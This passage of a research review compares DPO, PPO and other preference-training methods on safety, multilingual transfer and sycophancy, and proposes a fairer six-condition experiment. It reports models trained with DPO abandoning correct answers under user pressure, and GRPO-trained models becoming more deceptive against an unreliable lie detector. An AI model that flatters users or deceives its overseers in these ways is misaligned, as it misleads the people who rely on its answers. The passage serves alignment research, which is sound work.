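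The safety results are just as mixed. The preference data covered cybercrime, and the unfamiliar test prompts were about violence and physical harm. With Olmo 3 and an SFT stage that covered both subjects, DPO's answers on violence were safe about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for PPO and 43% for GRPO. When a stronger model's answers supplied the training data for violence, GRPO reached 96%, while DPO lowered the SFT model's score from 95.6% to 63.1%. A moderation classifier produced these scores, and the test included no harmless requests.

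*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* reports win rates of 54.0% for RLOO and 47.0% for DPO with preference data in 23 languages. When the preference data covered only English or five languages, RLOO also transferred better to languages outside that data. Scores on a multilingual knowledge exam barely changed, from 48.2 before training to 48.0 with RLOO and 48.5 with DPO.

This 2024 comparison used offline DPO, so RLOO's lead could come from training on newly generated answers. *MAPO* (2024) also used PPO and DPO across languages, but it aimed to bring a model's reasoning in other languages closer to its reasoning in English. A translation model supplied the scores, so the experiment did not test human preferences. A more relevant test for general alignment would check whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in Swahili, and whether it is equally truthful in both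 languages.

### Sycophancy, deception and longer interactions

None of the ten studies measures sycophancy, and recent work on Olmo 3 suggests that this is a serious omission. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model after each training stage. They challenged each of its correct answers to 1,000 factual questions in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that it correct itself immediately. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards left the rate about the same.

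Nothing in the preference pairs would obviously train a model to be sycophantic. Only 4% involved more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 examples. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

The difference seems to come from the models that wrote the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, and the larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give way under pressure. DPO on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. SFT on the preferred answers from the full dataset raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast between the answers mattered more than the preferred answers themselves.

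Tülu 3's original DPO stage, whose answers came from a mixed pool of models, slightly reduced sycophancy, so it would go too far to call sycophancy a built-in feature of DPO, as Blank and colleagues nearly do. Their test counts only switches from right to wrong answers, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. But sycophancy is hard to remove by cleaning the data. The team filtered out 60,000 pairs with little effect, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found almost no sycophantic signal in the individual pairs.

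RLHF should pass on the sycophancy too if a reward model trained on these pairs learned the whole contrast between the two Qwen models, but it might not if the reward model learned only that one model's answers are more accurate and complete. Blank and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia in which a reward model learns a general preference for agreement and training then amplifies it, but they found no such preference in the Olmo 3 pairs.

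One comparison tested DPO and six related losses but did not include RLHF. *TD-DPO* (2026), on reducing sycophancy in conversations about autism care, reports results for DPO variants and SFT. There appears to be no published experiment that trains models with DPO and with RLHF and then measures sycophancy.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) directly compares GRPO and DPO on deception. When the lie detector used in labelling was unreliable, models trained with GRPO were far more deceptive than those trained with DPO.

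The ten studies also give no separate scores for long conversations or for agents that use tools, though other researchers may have compared the methods there. Separate scores matter because a model can refuse a harmful request in its first reply and give in at the twentieth, or decline to describe an action that it would carry out with a tool.

### Four threats to a fair comparison

Comparisons of PPO and DPO can be biased when one method is tuned better than the other. In the experiments of Karouzos and colleagues, when a stronger model supplied the safety answers for Llama, every method except PPO exceeded 95% safety on the unfamiliar subject. GRPO succeeded even though, like PPO, it learned from a reward model trained on those answers, so PPO probably failed because of poor settings. Its failure therefore doesn't show that RLHF cannot teach safety. Xu and colleagues had already shown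 in 2024 that tuning could turn PPO from harmful to useful on programming. Unequal tuning can also disadvantage DPO, as it may have in the work of Bhatia and colleagues, who gave DPO a much higher learning rate than PPO.

At 0.5 billion parameters, Li's reinforcement learning run used 46 times as much computation as the best offline methods and scored slightly lower. Even a slightly higher score would not have shown that reinforcement learning was the better use of the budget, because a developer could instead have tried dozens of DPO settings, collected more preference pairs or trained a larger model.

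In the experiments of Ivison and colleagues, PPO would train on about 61,000 on-policy answers that offline DPO doesn't use, if it generated one for each of the 60,908 prompts. This is fair for comparing the two methods as developers normally use them, but not for finding out whether the reinforcement learning update itself helps.

**The comparisons use too few runs.** Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model with DPO twice, with different random seeds, and the scores were 16.5% and 12.4%. These scores imply a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, though two runs give only a rough estimate. With that much variation, detecting a true difference of two points 80% of the time would take more than 30 runs of each method. At 1.5 billion parameters, where the standard deviation was about 0.6, three or four runs would be enough. An average over many benchmarks should vary less than one maths score,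 but researchers can't check this with a single run of each method.

### A fairer experiment

A study could avoid most of these problems by training one SFT model in six ways:

| Condition | Training answers | Source of labels or scores |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Preferred answers from the dataset | None |
| Shuffled DPO | Fixed pairs | Preferred and rejected labels assigned at random |
| Offline DPO | Fixed pairs | Original labels |
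| Self-labelled online DPO | Fresh answers | The offline DPO model's implicit reward |
| Online DPO | Fresh answers | Separate reward model |
| PPO | Fresh answers | The same separate reward model |

Comparing PPO with online DPO would test the reinforcement learning update, because both would use fresh answers and the same reward model. Comparing the two online DPO conditions would show what a separate reward model adds. The shuffled condition comes from *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which used it as a placebo in an experiment on reducing sycophancy. In this condition, the model gets the same number of updates but no consistent preference to learn, so any change in its behaviour is a side effect of the training.

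The preference data should contain contrasts in safety, truthfulness and values, and the two answers in each pair should be similar in length and tone. The data should also include harmless requests and prompts in which the user is right, so that neither method trains the model to refuse every request or contradict every user.

Researchers should try the same number of settings for every method and choose among them using prompts that aren't in the final tests. A PPO model that does worse than its SFT starting point on familiar prompts should count as a failed run, not as evidence about RLHF. The researchers should publish one comparison with equal numbers of labels and another with equal compute. They should also repeat the experiment with a second model family and, if possible, a much larger model, since rankings have changed with both.

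The outcomes need separate scores:

- **Safety:** how often the model answers harmful requests and refuses harmless ones, including after an answer has begun badly.
- **Truthfulness:** the numbers of correct and incorrect claims, counted separately.
- **Sycophancy:** how often the model abandons a right answer under pressure, and how often it accepts a valid correction.
- **Values:** which option the model chooses when it can answer only by choosing, and whether it acts on the same view when it has tools.
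- **Unfamiliar conditions:** the same four measures in a language, a subject and a length of conversation that the preference data did not cover.
- **Format and tone:** length, layout and repeated templates, reported on their own.

If researchers use another model to rewrite the open-ended replies in a neutral style before scoring, they would have to check a sample of the rewrites by hand, since that model might correct an error or soften a refusal. They should also publish the scores for the original replies. If one method scores higher only on the originals, its advantage is probably stylistic.

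Such a study would take a lot of compute. At the speeds Ivison and colleagues reported for UltraFeedback, ten PPO runs would occupy their hardware for about 30 days, and ten offline DPO runs for less than four. A team with less compute could limit the study to offline DPO, online DPO and PPO. It could not then separate the effect of fresh answers from that of the reward model, but it could still test whether PPO improves on DPO when DPO has both.
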